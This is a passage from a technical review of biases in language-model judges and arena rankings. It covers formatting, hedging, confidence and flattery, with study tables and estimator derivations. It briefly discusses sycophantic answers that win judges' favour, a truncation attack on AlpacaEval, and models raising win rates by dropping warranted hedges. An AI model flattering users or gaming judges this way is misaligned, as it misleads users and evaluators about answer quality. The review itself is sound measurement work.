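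### Publishing both rankings

Since neither ranking proved better, Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing the two side by side, with the controls chosen in advance. A large gap between a model's two ranks means that its position depends heavily on presentation. They also want arenas to say what an adjustment removes and to describe it as a choice.

This advice is relevant to Compar:IA itself, where the lead researcher works. According to the site, its ranking reflects users' subjective preferences, not the accuracy of the answers. The raw ranking fits that description better, since voters' preferences include a liking for well-laid-out answers, but visitors see the adjusted ranking unless they turn the adjustment off.

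Zilinskas and colleagues also call for experiments in which an arena randomly varies or standardises the formatting of otherwise identical answers. If signalling explains the difference between short and long conversations, adding or removing formatting cues should change more votes after one answer than after several.

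## Experiments that change the formatting and keep the content

Most of the coefficients so far come from answers whose formatting nobody controlled, so they may also include the effect of better content in well-formatted answers. Several groups have instead varied the formatting themselves and used a model judge, which avoids the need to recruit voters.

### What a rewrite identifies

Suppose a judge compares a markdown answer with a content-preserving rewrite in plain prose. Both versions have the same substance, so their strengths cancel in the regression:

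log odds that the markdown version wins = (θ − θ) + γ · Δ = γ · Δ

If the markdown version wins 70% of such comparisons, the effect γ · Δ is ln(0.70 / 0.30), or 0.85. Unlike an estimate from a regression on ordinary answers, this one can't include the effect of how carefully the answer was written, because that is the same in both versions.

Shin and Sala (2026), in *VoirDire*, prove a similar result for panels of judges that give scores. They write the panel's scores for one answer as

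x = u · q + v · c

where q is the answer's quality, c is a nuisance feature, and u and v describe how strongly each judge responds to them. If q and c are independent and follow the same normal distribution, and u and v are perpendicular and of equal length, even unlimited scores can't reveal which of the two is the response to quality. With two judges, for example, the first might respond only to quality and the second only to formatting, or the reverse, and the scores would look the same. When the same judges also score a rewrite, subtracting one set of scores from the other removes u · q. What remains is the response to formatting, plus noise.

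The experiment measures how one kind of edit affects one judge's verdicts, but it can't show whether formatting should affect them.

### Markdown against plain prose

Soumik ran this experiment in 2025 with five model judges. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 50 questions, ten from each of five topics, once in markdown and once in plain prose. The judges saw every pair in both orders and could declare a tie. The bias score is the share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for prose. If a tie counts as half a win, a score of b corresponds to a markdown win rate of (1 + b) / 2.

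| Judge | Bias score | Win rate | Maths | Coding | Facts | Instructions | Creative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | 88% | +1.00 | +0.85 | +0.90 | +0.80 | +0.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | 86% | +0.95 | +0.85 | +0.80 | +0.60 | +0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | 84% | +1.00 | +0.90 | +1.00 | +0.50 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.40 | 70% | +0.25 | +0.40 | +0.70 | +0.55 | +0.10 |
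| GPT-4o | +0.10 | 55% | +0.35 | −0.15 | +0.40 | +0.35 | −0.45 |

Each topic had only ten questions, but every judge had its lowest score in creative writing. Soumik suggests that headings and lists may make technical answers easier to read, in which case part of the score reflects a real advantage. Applying Claude's overall score to every topic would adjust the creative writing results for a preference that Claude didn't show there.

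The pairs may also differ in more than layout. In another part of the study, Gemini 2.5 Flash had to expand short answers, but 16 of its 50 rewrites were shorter than the originals. A model that fails at this simple task may also drop or add details when it converts markdown to prose.

### What 30 pairs can show

To find out whether people share the preference, Soumik and a volunteer each chose between the two versions in 30 pairs. They picked the markdown version in 63% and 50% of pairs, or 57% overall. Soumik excluded another volunteer, who had chosen the first answer every time.

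The 95% interval for the 57% runs from about 44% to 70%, so these readers may have clearly preferred markdown or slightly preferred prose. The interval covers only chance variation in these two people's verdicts, and other readers could have quite different tastes. One of the two designed the study, and they agreed on 53% of the pairs, about as often as two people choosing independently would.

The comparison is still informative for the most biased judges. On the same 30 pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose markdown 97% of the time, 40 points above the human rate, and chance is unlikely to explain that gap. For Llama, Soumik reports 73%, a gap of 17 points, which is within the margin of error. But Llama chose prose in only one of the remaining pairs and called the rest ties. If each tie counts as half a win, Llama's rate is 85%. Counted the same way, GPT-4o's rate is 57%, the same as the human rate,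 though with 30 pairs the match could easily be luck.

### Which prompts reduced the preference

Step-by-step analysis was the most effective prompting strategy, but it removed only about a third of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and Claude's preference for markdown, measured in log odds. Asking twice with the answers swapped changed the bias scores by at most 0.06. A small change is expected because a judge that favors markdown will choose it in either position.

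A third strategy combined the analysis with a scoring rubric and swapped positions. It lowered the score slightly for Gemini 2.5 Pro (to 0.74) and Llama (to 0.35) but raised Claude's from 0.68 to 0.73. It also increased Claude's agreement with human labels on MT-Bench from 58.0% to 69.5%, so better agreement with people on ordinary comparisons doesn't prove that a prompt has reduced formatting bias. None of the strategies included an instruction to ignore formatting or normalised the answers first, so the study didn't test the two measures that Soumik recommends.

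### Rewriting twice

The second rewrite in *RATE* is meant to cancel side effects of rewriting, such as corrected spelling or an added explanation. Reber, Richardson and colleagues designed the method for reward models, which score one answer at a time.

Let R(y) be the score of answer y, and let Re(y, w) be a rewrite that has the attribute if w = 1 and lacks it if w = 0. For an answer that has markdown, the obvious estimate is R(y) − R(Re(y, 0)). This compares an original with a rewrite, so it includes everything else the rewriting model changed. RATE instead restores the markdown with a second rewrite and compares the two rewrites. The estimators are

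effect for answers with the attribute = average of [ R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0)) ]

effect for answers without it = average of [ R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0)) ]

The overall effect is the average of these two, weighted by the number of answers of each kind.

To see why the side effects cancel, split the score into two parts:

R = f(W, Z) + g(ξ)

W is the attribute, Z is everything that rewriting leaves alone, and ξ is everything it may alter by accident, such as spelling. Let ḡ be the average of g after a rewrite. For an answer with the attribute, the expected results are

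single rewrite: f(1, Z) + g(ξ) − f(0, Z) − ḡ = effect + [ g(ξ) − ḡ ]

double rewrite: f(1, Z) + ḡ − f(0, Z) − ḡ = effect

The rewrites don't have to be perfect, but the proof assumes that their accidental changes follow the same distribution whether the model adds or removes the attribute, and that the effect of these changes on the score is simply added to the attribute's effect.

The researchers tested this on film reviews, using "starts with a vowel" as an attribute that shouldn't affect the score. They added typos to the reviews that started with a vowel and had GPT-4o rewrite them. In one example, the original scored −7.6. The first rewrite removed the initial vowel but also fixed the typos, and it scored −5.6. The second rewrite restored the vowel and still scored −5.6. The single-rewrite estimate, which compares the original with the first rewrite, is −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0, all due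 to typos. The double-rewrite estimate, which compares the two rewrites, is 0. Over the whole dataset, the single-rewrite estimate became more negative as the researchers added typos, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

In a test of how review length affects a sentiment classifier, both methods correctly estimated an effect close to zero. However, the single-rewrite estimate drifted as the researchers increased the share of long reviews that were positive.

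The paper also prints eight randomly chosen answers from an experiment on length, with their scores. On average, the longer versions of these eight score 0.019 higher by the single-rewrite method and 0.002 higher by the double-rewrite method. Eight answers are far too few to estimate the effect of length, but one of them shows why the two methods differ. The original answer puts a list of the advantages of solid-state drives on a single line. GPT-4o was supposed only to lengthen it, but also set it out as a proper list, and the second rewrite kept that layout. The single-rewrite method counts the tidier layout as an effect of length.

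### Where the cancellation may fail

When a model removes markdown by turning a list into prose, it has to supply connecting words, and when it turns prose into a list, it may cut some. In *RewardExplainer* (2026), GPT-5-mini rated the quality of ordinary rewrites at 9.38 out of 10 when the task was to add an attribute and 7.97 when it was to remove one. This is only indirect evidence that accidental changes depend on the direction of the rewrite, because the ratings don't separate those changes from a failure to remove the attribute. An evaluator can check for the most obvious problem, a difference in length, by comparing the two rewrites.

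More careful instructions only partly keep the content fixed. In *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024), a prompt for making answers concise tells the rewriting model never to change the core meaning or correct factual errors. But it also tells the model to eliminate "helpful tips", which some users would consider content.

Some features can be changed without a language model. A short script can delete the asterisks around bold words without changing any words, so a single edit is enough. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) describes an equally simple edit, which adds a bullet in front of an otherwise unchanged answer. The measured preference depends on the answer's length, since one bullet changes the look of a short phrase more than that of a paragraph. Evaluators should therefore test edits about as large as the differences between the models they are comparing.

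The measured effect also depends on which answers the evaluator rewrites. Models tend to use markdown where it suits the content, so removing it from those answers may lower the win rate more than adding it to other answers would raise it. To correct the win rate of a model that formats selectively, an evaluator needs the effect of removing markdown from answers that already have it. That figure would probably be too large for a model instructed to use markdown everywhere, like the Llama version that Arena-Hard-Auto penalised so heavily.

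### From scores to pairwise verdicts

A footnote in *RATE* points out that the method extends to judges that compare two answers. The simplest way is to have the judge compare the two rewrites with each other, in both orders. Alternatively, each rewrite can face the same answer b from another model:

effect = log odds[ Re(Re(y, 0), 1) beats b ] − log odds[ Re(y, 0) beats b ]

The additivity assumption then applies to log odds. It would be implausible for win probabilities, which can't exceed 100%. An effect of 0.5 in log odds raises a win probability of 50% by 12 points, but raises a win probability of 90% by only 4 points. A judge that only names a winner gives no log odds for a single comparison, so the evaluator needs either the probabilities behind the verdict or many repeated verdicts.

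The two designs can also give different results. When a judge compares two versions of one answer, only the formatting differs, so a judge that has to pick a winner may give it more weight than it would in an ordinary comparison. Comparing each version with a third answer is closer to what happens on a leaderboard.

### How large the effects are

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, collected answers that contained a given pattern, removed only that pattern, and had GPT-4 Turbo and six open preference models choose between the two versions. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which the version with the pattern won. Each figure comes from 200 pairs and has a margin of error of up to 7 points.

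| Judge | Bold | List | Emoji | Exclamation mark | Link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5 | 75.8 | 86.8 | 80.5 | 87.3 |
| Skywork-Critic | 99.3 | 88.8 | 97.3 | 77.8 | 75.0 |
| Pairwise-model | 97.0 | 93.5 | 70.5 | 64.3 | 84.8 |
| ArmoRM | 98.0 | 50.5 | 55.0 | 34.5 | 27.0 |
| FsfairX | 95.5 | 68.5 | 15.0 | 28.5 | 64.5 |
| OffsetBias | 77.5 | 84.0 | 28.0 | 38.0 | 62.0 |
| Zephyr | 37.5 | 50.0 | 26.5 | 72.0 | 58.0 |

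Bold text helps a response with every judge except Zephyr, while emoji help with some judges and hurt with others. An evaluator who uses one judge's emoji effect to correct another judge's win rates could therefore adjust them in the wrong direction. The preference for links is harder to interpret, because deleting a link may remove information as well as formatting.

Small differences in training can produce large differences in these preferences. Zhang and colleagues found that a reward model's preference for lists rose from 51% to 77.5% when pairs in which the answer with a list won were added as 0.7% of its training data. OffsetBias, a version of FsfairX retrained to remove several biases but not formatting bias, has a weaker preference for bold text than FsfairX but a stronger preference for lists.

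The 89.5% for bold text corresponds to 2.14 in log odds. On Arena-Hard-Auto, where GPT-4 Turbo was also the judge, the regression attributed only about 0.30 to Llama's extra markdown. The prompts and the amounts of formatting differ between the studies, but a gap this wide suggests that the direct design greatly overstates how much formatting contributes when the answers also differ in content.

*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer judges on answers of unequal quality. Its benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, starts from pairs of answers in which people preferred one. For the formatting test, Gemini 2.0 Flash removed attractive formatting from the better answer and added it to the worse one. The share of a judge's originally correct verdicts that became wrong was 12.2% for Kimi-K2, 13.7% for o4-mini, 17.6% for DeepSeek-R1, 22.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and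 41.1% for the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo. For four models fine-tuned as judges, it ranged from 35.9% to 61.9%.

These shares could be too low. To ensure that the rewrites hadn't changed which answer was better, the researchers kept only pairs for which Gemini 2.5 Pro still agreed with the human choice, which left 304 of 500. But in Soumik's study, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the strongest preference for markdown, so the filter may have discarded the pairs in which formatting is most persuasive.

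They could also be too high, because the measure ignores verdicts that change from wrong to right. Over all twelve biases in the benchmark, Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 384 verdicts from right to wrong and 291 from wrong to right, a net loss of only 2 percentage points of accuracy, so much of its apparent sensitivity may be ordinary inconsistency. GPT-3.5 Turbo changed 1,087 from right to wrong and 118 from wrong to right, a clear sign of bias.

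### Normalising the answers or instructing the judge

Normalising both answers to the same format gives a win rate that estimates the controlled direct effect at that format and doesn't require estimating a coefficient. Telling the judge to disregard formatting takes less work, but it works only if the judge can comply without also ignoring differences that matter.

In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) compared the two approaches for another presentation feature, the display of sources. When two answers had the same content, GPT-5.5 preferred the one with citations and source labels 85.8% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 preferred it 50.9% of the time, and DeepSeek V4-Flash 47.2%. The researchers also built 100 pairs in which both answers were correct but the one with citations left out a step of the supporting argument. Two annotators both preferred the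 complete answer in 91 of these pairs.

They then gave the judges five increasingly strict prompts. The fourth required them to put correctness first, and the fifth required a tie if the answers did not differ in substance. The strict prompts eliminated the preference for citations, but they also made the judges overlook the missing step. With the fourth prompt, Claude chose the complete answer 71.5% of the time and declared a tie the rest of the time. With the fifth, the share of cases in which GPT-5.5 chose the complete answer fell from 100% to 2%. If ties count as half a win, a model that always gave the complete answer would have a win rate of 86% with Claude as the judge and 51% with GPT-5.5.

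The 100% came from the plainest prompt, which didn't mention citations. The preference for citations did no harm on these pairs because the difference in content outweighed it. The strict prompts solved a problem that arises mainly between answers of nearly equal quality, but they made the judgments less informative about pairs with a larger difference in quality.

Normalising avoided that loss. In a first call, the model recorded each answer's conclusion, how completely it was supported and any unsupported claims, leaving out the citations. In a second call, it compared the records. All three judges chose the complete answer at least 97% of the time, at 5.3 to 5.9 times the cost of a single call. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the first call does part of the judging, since it notes missing support. Their results might not carry over to markdown, which is easier to remove than a citation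 that forms part of an argument.

A script that deletes markdown markers takes little compute but can leave a table or a nested list unreadable. A language model produces better prose, but it may also correct errors in the answer. In the film-review experiment, GPT-4o fixed typos without being asked. Having correct spelling in both versions helps RATE, which aims to isolate a single attribute, but it would distort a leaderboard because a careless model would no longer be penalized for its mistakes.

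Normalisation can also test whether style causes a judge's errors. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) examines 72 student solutions that a model judge had scored very inaccurately. After the solutions were rewritten in a standard format that kept the reasoning, 88.9% of the scores were still far off. The judge had trouble with the students' reasoning, so correcting for presentation would have achieved little.

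Instructions that don't name the feature are even weaker. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) found that a strict scoring prompt lowered average scores from about 8.5 to 5.5 out of 10. But with or without step-by-step reasoning, the judges still marked answers down for irrelevant cues, such as a note that most reviewers had disliked the answer. The study didn't test markdown.

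### Subtracting the measured effect

An evaluator can also subtract the judge's formatting preference after the judging, without changing the answers or the prompt. Suppose Llama 3.3-70B is the judge, model A always writes markdown and model B always writes plain prose. A's raw win rate is 65%, or 0.62 in log odds. In Soumik's experiment, this judge preferred markdown 70% of the time, or 0.85 in log odds. The adjusted log odds are 0.62 − 0.85 = −0.23, so A's adjusted win rate is 44%, which is lower than B's.

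With 50 questions, the 70% has a margin of error of up to about 13 points, so the adjusted win rate could range from 28% (if the true figure is 83%) to 58% (if it is 57%). We would need many more questions to tell which model is better.

Subtracting the formatting effect from an average win rate also over-adjusts. Suppose that with equal formatting A wins 95% of the time on two fifths of the prompts, 5% on another two fifths and 50% on the rest, for an average of 50%. Markdown adds 0.85 to the log odds on every prompt, which raises the three probabilities to 98%, 11% and 70%, and the average to 57.5%. Subtracting 0.85 from the log odds of that average gives 37%, which is 13 points too low. Markdown changed few verdicts because content decided most of them, but the subtraction adjusts the average as if every prompt were a close contest.

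If the judge returns probabilities, the evaluator can avoid this error by subtracting 0.85 from the log odds of each comparison before averaging, which recovers the 50%. This correction still assumes that the effect is as large between different answers as between two versions of the same answer. The figures for GPT-4 Turbo suggest that the direct design overstates the effect. If it does, the evaluator should measure the effect against a third answer instead.

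Shin and Sala apply a similar correction to scores from a panel of small open models. They measure how each judge's scores shift when a rewrite changes only presentation, shrink the patterns of scores that shift most, and give less weight to sensitive judges. When GPT-4 added bold text and emoji to answers, the panel's average score moved by 0.51 points and its corrected score by 0.30. Some of the remaining movement may be deserved, since GPT-4 sometimes expanded the answers too. On votes from Chatbot Arena, the corrected panel predicted the human choice 64.6% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the best method that used no rewrites, so the correction doesn't seem to have removed much of what the voters valued.

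## Hedging, confidence and politeness before model judges

Unlike removing bold formatting, removing a hedge such as "I am not sure" may change what an answer claims, because the hedge indicates how far the reader should rely on the answer. To test whether a judge treats hedges and boosters sensibly, an evaluator needs answers whose correctness is already known.

### Hedges and boosters in EMBER

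*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced EMBER, a benchmark of such answers. It uses 823 instructions, each with one correct and one incorrect answer. GPT-4o added a hedge, a booster or nothing to each answer, which gave nine combinations, and people checked the results. The phrases were the 20 hedges and 20 boosters that language models used most often in an earlier study. Each judge saw every pair in both orders and had to name the correct answer. The judges are now out of date, but few later tests separate the combinations of wording as cleanly. The table shows the accuracy in percent for five of the nine combinations.

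| Judge | No markers | Correct answer hedged | Correct answer boosted | Incorrect answer hedged | Both hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 46.8 | 67.4 | 94.1 | 78.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 77.3 | 58.0 | 70.4 | 90.4 | 81.0 |
| Llama-3-70B | 88.5 | 72.0 | 83.3 | 95.5 | 87.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 92.9 | 86.3 | 89.8 | 94.9 | 91.4 |
| GPT-4o | 93.3 | 88.3 | 90.9 | 96.2 | 93.1 |

Hedging only the correct answer lowered every judge's accuracy, and Llama-3-8B's fell below chance. Hedging both answers made little difference. Boosters, which make a statement more emphatic, also counted against an answer, though less than hedges did.

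GPT-4o loses 5 points and Llama-3-8B loses 30, but in log odds the losses are 0.61 and 1.34, so GPT-4o's is nearly half of Llama-3-8B's. GPT-4o's penalty changes few verdicts here because one answer in each pair is plainly wrong. If the two answers were equally good, the same penalty would give the hedged one a 35% win rate.

The paper also tested more evenly matched answers, with Llama-3-70B as the judge. The stronger of two GPT models won 58.6% of comparisons when neither model's answers had markers, and 22.8% when the researchers hedged its answers. Its log odds of winning fell by 1.57, compared with 1.10 for the same judge in the table. Hedging can therefore reverse a ranking even when the judge usually recognises a correct answer.

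### How people judged the same kind of answer

EMBER also has 2,000 answers to factual questions, which the judge marks as correct or incorrect given a reference answer. When GPT-4's correct answers contained hedges, GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 92.7% to 73.7%, and Llama-3-8B's fell from 95.0% to 47.8%. The paper describes GPT-4 Turbo as an exception that preferred answers with markers. But its separate results for the two source datasets imply that the main results swap this judge's figures for correct and incorrect answers. With the swap corrected, GPT-4 Turbo accepted 91.7% of the plain correct answers and 88.5% of the hedged ones.

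Nine people did the same task on 100 of the answers, with three people assigned to each version. Their accuracy was 87.3% for both plain and boosted answers and 87.0% for hedged ones. GPT-4o's comparable accuracy as a judge, calculated by weighting its published results over all 2,000 answers, fell about ten points with hedges, from 89.6% to 79.7%.

This comparison covers only part of what a win rate measures. People had the reference answer in front of them, so they could ignore the wording and check for a match. The researchers didn't ask them to choose between a hedged and an unhedged answer, so the test doesn't show which one people would rather receive.

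Some of the hedges also change an answer's meaning. "I don't know", "I cannot provide a definitive answer" and "seems unlikely" make up about a fifth of the inserted hedges. In one example, the answer names the actor after a disclaimer that it can't be definitive. A judge could reasonably read that as a refusal or a contradiction.

The researchers tried two remedies on Llama-3-70B and conclude that both helped somewhat. Warning the judge that markers may be deceiving reduced the pairwise loss from 16.5 to 14.2 points, and asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced it to 7.7. But in log odds the loss barely changed, from 1.10 to 0.97 with the warning and 0.99 with reasoning. Reasoning mostly made the judge better at spotting the correct answer, which left fewer close calls where a hedge could change the verdict. On GPT-4's correct answers to the factual questions, both remedies made the loss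 larger, from 3.0 points with the ordinary prompt to 4.3 with the warning and 13.6 with reasoning.

Newer judges are less easily swayed by confident wording. In JudgeBiasBench, Zhou and colleagues removed confident wording from the better answer and added it to the worse one. This reversed 5.9% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correct verdicts, 9.0% of Kimi-K2's, 10.3% of o4-mini's and 11.6% of DeepSeek-R1's, compared with 35.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. All five judges were more sensitive to formatting than to confident wording. The figures again leave out verdicts that changed from wrong to right.

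*The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) also pairs assertive wrong answers with hedged correct ones. This design may understate how much hedging hurts an answer, because a judge can also penalize the wrong answer for its assertive wording. In EMBER, GPT-4o chose the correct answer 90.3% of the time on such pairs, but 88.3% of the time when the correct answer was hedged and the wrong one was plain.

### Confident and cautious versions of 504 papers

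*Style over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment with current models, on peer review. It used 504 submissions to the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, half of them accepted and half rejected. Claude Opus 5 rewrote each paper once to sound more confident and once to sound more cautious, with instructions to keep all claims, results and citations. Six model reviewers then rated each version by itself from 1 to 10, so the comparison below is between two separate scores for the same paper. The last column counts a tie as half a win.

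| Reviewer | Confident version higher | Cautious version higher | Tie | Ratio | Win rate of confident version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 54% | 7.0 | 67% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52% | 9% | 39% | 6.0 | 72% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 36% | 10% | 55% | 3.7 | 63% |
| GLM 4.7 | 55% | 19% | 26% | 2.9 | 68% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 72% | 2.7 | 56% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 37% | 1.3 | 55% |

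The confident version scored higher 1.3 to 7.0 times as often as the cautious one, a statistically significant difference for every reviewer. Because this ratio leaves out ties, it exaggerates the differences between reviewers. Claude Sonnet 4.6's ratio is more than twice GLM 4.7's, but their win rates are about the same.

With an acceptance threshold of 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted only the confident version for 21.0% of papers and only the cautious version for 2.8%. Its average scores, 4.6 for confident versions and 4.2 for cautious ones, lie on either side of the threshold, so a small shift in score changes many decisions. Gemma 3 has a stronger preference by win rate, but only 0.2% of its decisions changed because it scored nearly every paper well above 4.5.

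The confident wording raised all six reviewers' scores for soundness, significance and evidence. In a parallel test, whether the English sounded native or non-native mainly affected clarity scores and had no significant effect on overall scores. The reviewers therefore seem to have treated confidence, but not fluency, as evidence about the research.

Agreement with human reviewers did not prevent a preference for confident wording. Of the three models compared, Claude Sonnet 4.6 best matched the scores of the conference's human reviewers, and did so slightly better than those reviewers matched one another. It also had the highest ratio in favour of confident wording. Macharla Vasu and colleagues didn't ask people to review the rewritten papers, so we don't know how far human reviewers would share this preference.

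The cautious versions were also further from normal writing than the confident ones. The original papers had 1.5 hedges per 1,000 words, the confident versions 0.8 and the cautious versions 13.6. All six reviewers scored the cautious versions significantly below the originals, but only GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3 scored the confident versions significantly above them. Most of the gap therefore comes from reviewers penalizing unusually heavy hedging.

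The cautious versions also preserved the content least well. They scored 0.895 on AlignScore, an automatic measure of factual consistency, while the confident versions scored 0.965. Removing hedges and boosters before the comparison raised the lower score to 0.935, so those words account for a little over half of the gap. The rest may reflect changes in meaning. In a sample passage about the experiment itself, "preserving" the research content became "seeking to preserve" it, which leaves open whether the attempt worked. A careful reviewer might well score the passage lower for that.

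### Separating hedges from boosters

To find out which words mattered, the researchers used a rule-based script to change hedges or boosters in the rewritten papers. The table shows how often the edited and unedited versions scored higher, in that order.

| Edit | Frequency per 1,000 words | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedges added to confident version | 0.7 → 7.0 | 7% / 23% | 6% / 39% | 26% / 40% |
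| Boosters removed from confident version | 3.2 → 1.4 | 14% / 15% | 14% / 23% | 28% / 31% |
| Boosters added to cautious version | 0.8 → 2.9 | 7% / 21% | 12% / 23% | 22% / 37% |

Hedges lowered the scores from all three reviewers. Removing boosters affected only Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores. Adding boosters to a cautious text lowered that model's scores, perhaps because a text that is both tentative and emphatic seems confused, or because the script produced awkward sentences.

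Seven hedges per 1,000 words lowered scores about as much as the 13.6 in the full cautious version. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored that full version lower than the confident one for 40% of papers and higher for 6%. Either the penalty levels off as hedges accumulate, or the script's hedges were clumsier than those of Claude Opus 5. If the penalty levels off, a regression that applies the same correction for every hedge will correct too little for a lightly hedged text and too much for a heavily hedged one.

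### Two models with the same number of hedges

The main problem with counting hedges, which a better curve wouldn't solve, is that the count doesn't show whether a model hedges the answers it gets wrong. Suppose models A and B each answer ten questions, get seven right and hedge three times. A hedges its three wrong answers. B hedges at random, so on average 2.1 of its hedges fall on correct answers and 0.9 on wrong ones. Users can trust every unhedged answer from A and check the other three, but they learn nothing from B's hedges, because B's hedged answers are right as often as its unhedged ones.

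Suppose a judge compares both models with the same opponent. A plain correct answer wins 80% of the time, a plain wrong answer wins 20%, and a hedge lowers the log odds of winning by 0.61, as it did with GPT-4o. Model A then wins 59.6% of the time and model B 58.9%, so A gets hardly any credit for hedging where it is weak. If the evaluator removes exactly the 0.61 penalty from each hedged comparison, even that small difference disappears, and both models have a win rate of 62.0%.

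An evaluator who estimates the coefficient from ordinary verdicts can end up removing the penalty for A's errors. All of A's hedged answers are wrong, so they lose often. As in the truncation attack on AlpacaEval, a regression with a separate coefficient for each model and no penalty on large coefficients attributes those losses to the hedges. A's adjusted win rate is then 80%, as if it had made no mistakes, and B's is 62%. A is the more useful model, but its adjusted win rate is high because the losses from its errors have been removed.

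Both results come from treating a hedge as equally undesirable wherever it appears. A regression could let the effect of a hedge depend on whether the answer is correct. That requires knowing which answers are correct, but an evaluator who knows this can score correctness and confidence directly.

### Scoring correctness and confidence separately

The Brier score measures how well stated probabilities match outcomes:

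Brier score = (1/n) · Σ (p_i − y_i)²

Here p_i is the stated probability that answer i is correct, and y_i is 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Macharla Vasu and colleagues used the same measure to check how well review scores predicted acceptance at the conference. Claude Sonnet 4.6's review scores, converted to probabilities, got 0.215 on this measure.

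To apply it to the ten questions, the evaluator has to turn wording into numbers. Let a plain answer mean 90% and a hedged answer 50%. Model A's seven correct answers each contribute (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, and its three hedged errors each contribute (0.5 − 0)² = 0.25:

A: (7 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.25) / 10 = 0.082

Model B's three hedged answers contribute 0.25 each, whether right or wrong. Of its seven plain answers, on average 4.9 are right and 2.1 are wrong, and each wrong one contributes (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81:

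B: (3 × 0.25 + 4.9 × 0.01 + 2.1 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.250

The evaluator would report 70% correct for both models, with Brier scores of 0.08 and 0.25. If A dropped its hedges and claimed 90% confidence every time, its Brier score would worsen to 0.25, the same as the other model's. Under the judge in the example, A would have gained by dropping its hedges.

The Brier score has this property in general. If an answer has a true chance q of being correct and the model states p, the expected contribution is

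q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

If a model states probability p for a claim when its evidence supports q, the derivative of its expected squared error with respect to p is 2(p − q), so the error is lowest when p = q. The model therefore can't improve its expected score by bluffing or by hedging everything.

The scores depend on what probability a hedge is taken to represent. If it is 70% instead of 50%, the scores are 0.15 and 0.24, closer together but in the same order. Evaluators should choose this probability before they see the results, or ask the models to state a percentage.

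A Brier score also requires questions that have a correct answer, and much of what people ask a chatbot does not. For these requests, an evaluator could check the factual claims in the answers and score the confidence attached to them, while a judge compares the rest. This takes more work than adding a hedging variable to a regression, but it separates warranted doubt from empty caution.

### Politeness, agreement and flattery

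Unlike a hedge, a courteous phrase usually doesn't indicate whether an answer is right, so it should be easier to test without changing the content. But experiments on friendly wording tend to mix courtesy with agreement or praise.

The clearest example is the sycophancy test by Bharadwaj and colleagues. They generated 100 questions that express an opinion, such as whether modern art is just lazy compared with classical techniques. GPT-4o then used the double-rewrite method to produce two answers to each question, one more agreeable and one without agreeable language. Three model judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) preferred the agreeable answer about 75–85% of the time, while people preferred it about half the time.

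That large gap isn't a measure of politeness, because the rewriting prompt asked GPT-4o to validate the user's perspective and mirror the user's language. One sample answer tells the user "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!" and calls the question insightful. On a question about lazy modern artists, a more agreeable answer may also take a different position on modern art. The judges could have been responding to the friendly tone, the compliment or the opinion.

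The same study shows the risk of assuming which way a judge leans. Before any correction, the reward models chose the sycophantic answer less often than people did. Fine-tuning them against sycophancy moved them further from people's choices, and their disagreement with the human majority rose from 40.6% to 44.4%. The 95% interval for that change runs from −11 to +19 points, so the increase could be noise, but there is no sign the correction helped.

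Zhou and colleagues come closer to separating tone from agreement by testing the two on different sets of answers. Their sycophancy test adds agreement or flattery to the worse answer, and their sentiment test changes its emotional tone, for instance by calling a false result wonderful and exciting. The table shows the share of originally correct verdicts that each change reversed.

| Judge | Agreement or flattery | Emotional tone |
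|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 8.1% | 5.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 9.2% | 6.7% |
| Kimi-K2 | 11.9% | 3.0% |
| o4-mini | 14.8% | 8.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 39.7% | 22.3% |

Tone had the smaller effect with every judge here, which suggests that judges favor sycophantic answers partly for their agreement or praise. Neither test covers answers that are polite without being excited, as a doctor's might be.

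*Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines tone even more broadly, as positive, agreeable or empathic wording. Its six judges, which include GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave almost all kinds of altered answers lower average scores than the originals. This is weak evidence that judges dislike a warm tone, because the researchers had picked 50 questions whose original answers already scored near the top of a ten-point scale, which left altered answers little room to improve. Other research on politeness addresses a different question. *Should I Be Polite to My LLM Relevance Judge?* (2026), for example, varies the tone of the instructions to the judge, not the tone of the answers.

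### A regression with separate social attributes

Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, keep these qualities apart in a regression. They asked 21 model judges to compare 50,013 pairs of answers overall and on each of 87 attributes. Politeness, respectfulness, warmth, friendliness and empathy are separate attributes, and so is sycophancy. Hedging, confidence and calibration are separate too. For each judge, the researchers then fitted

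P(judge prefers A) = logistic(b + w · d)

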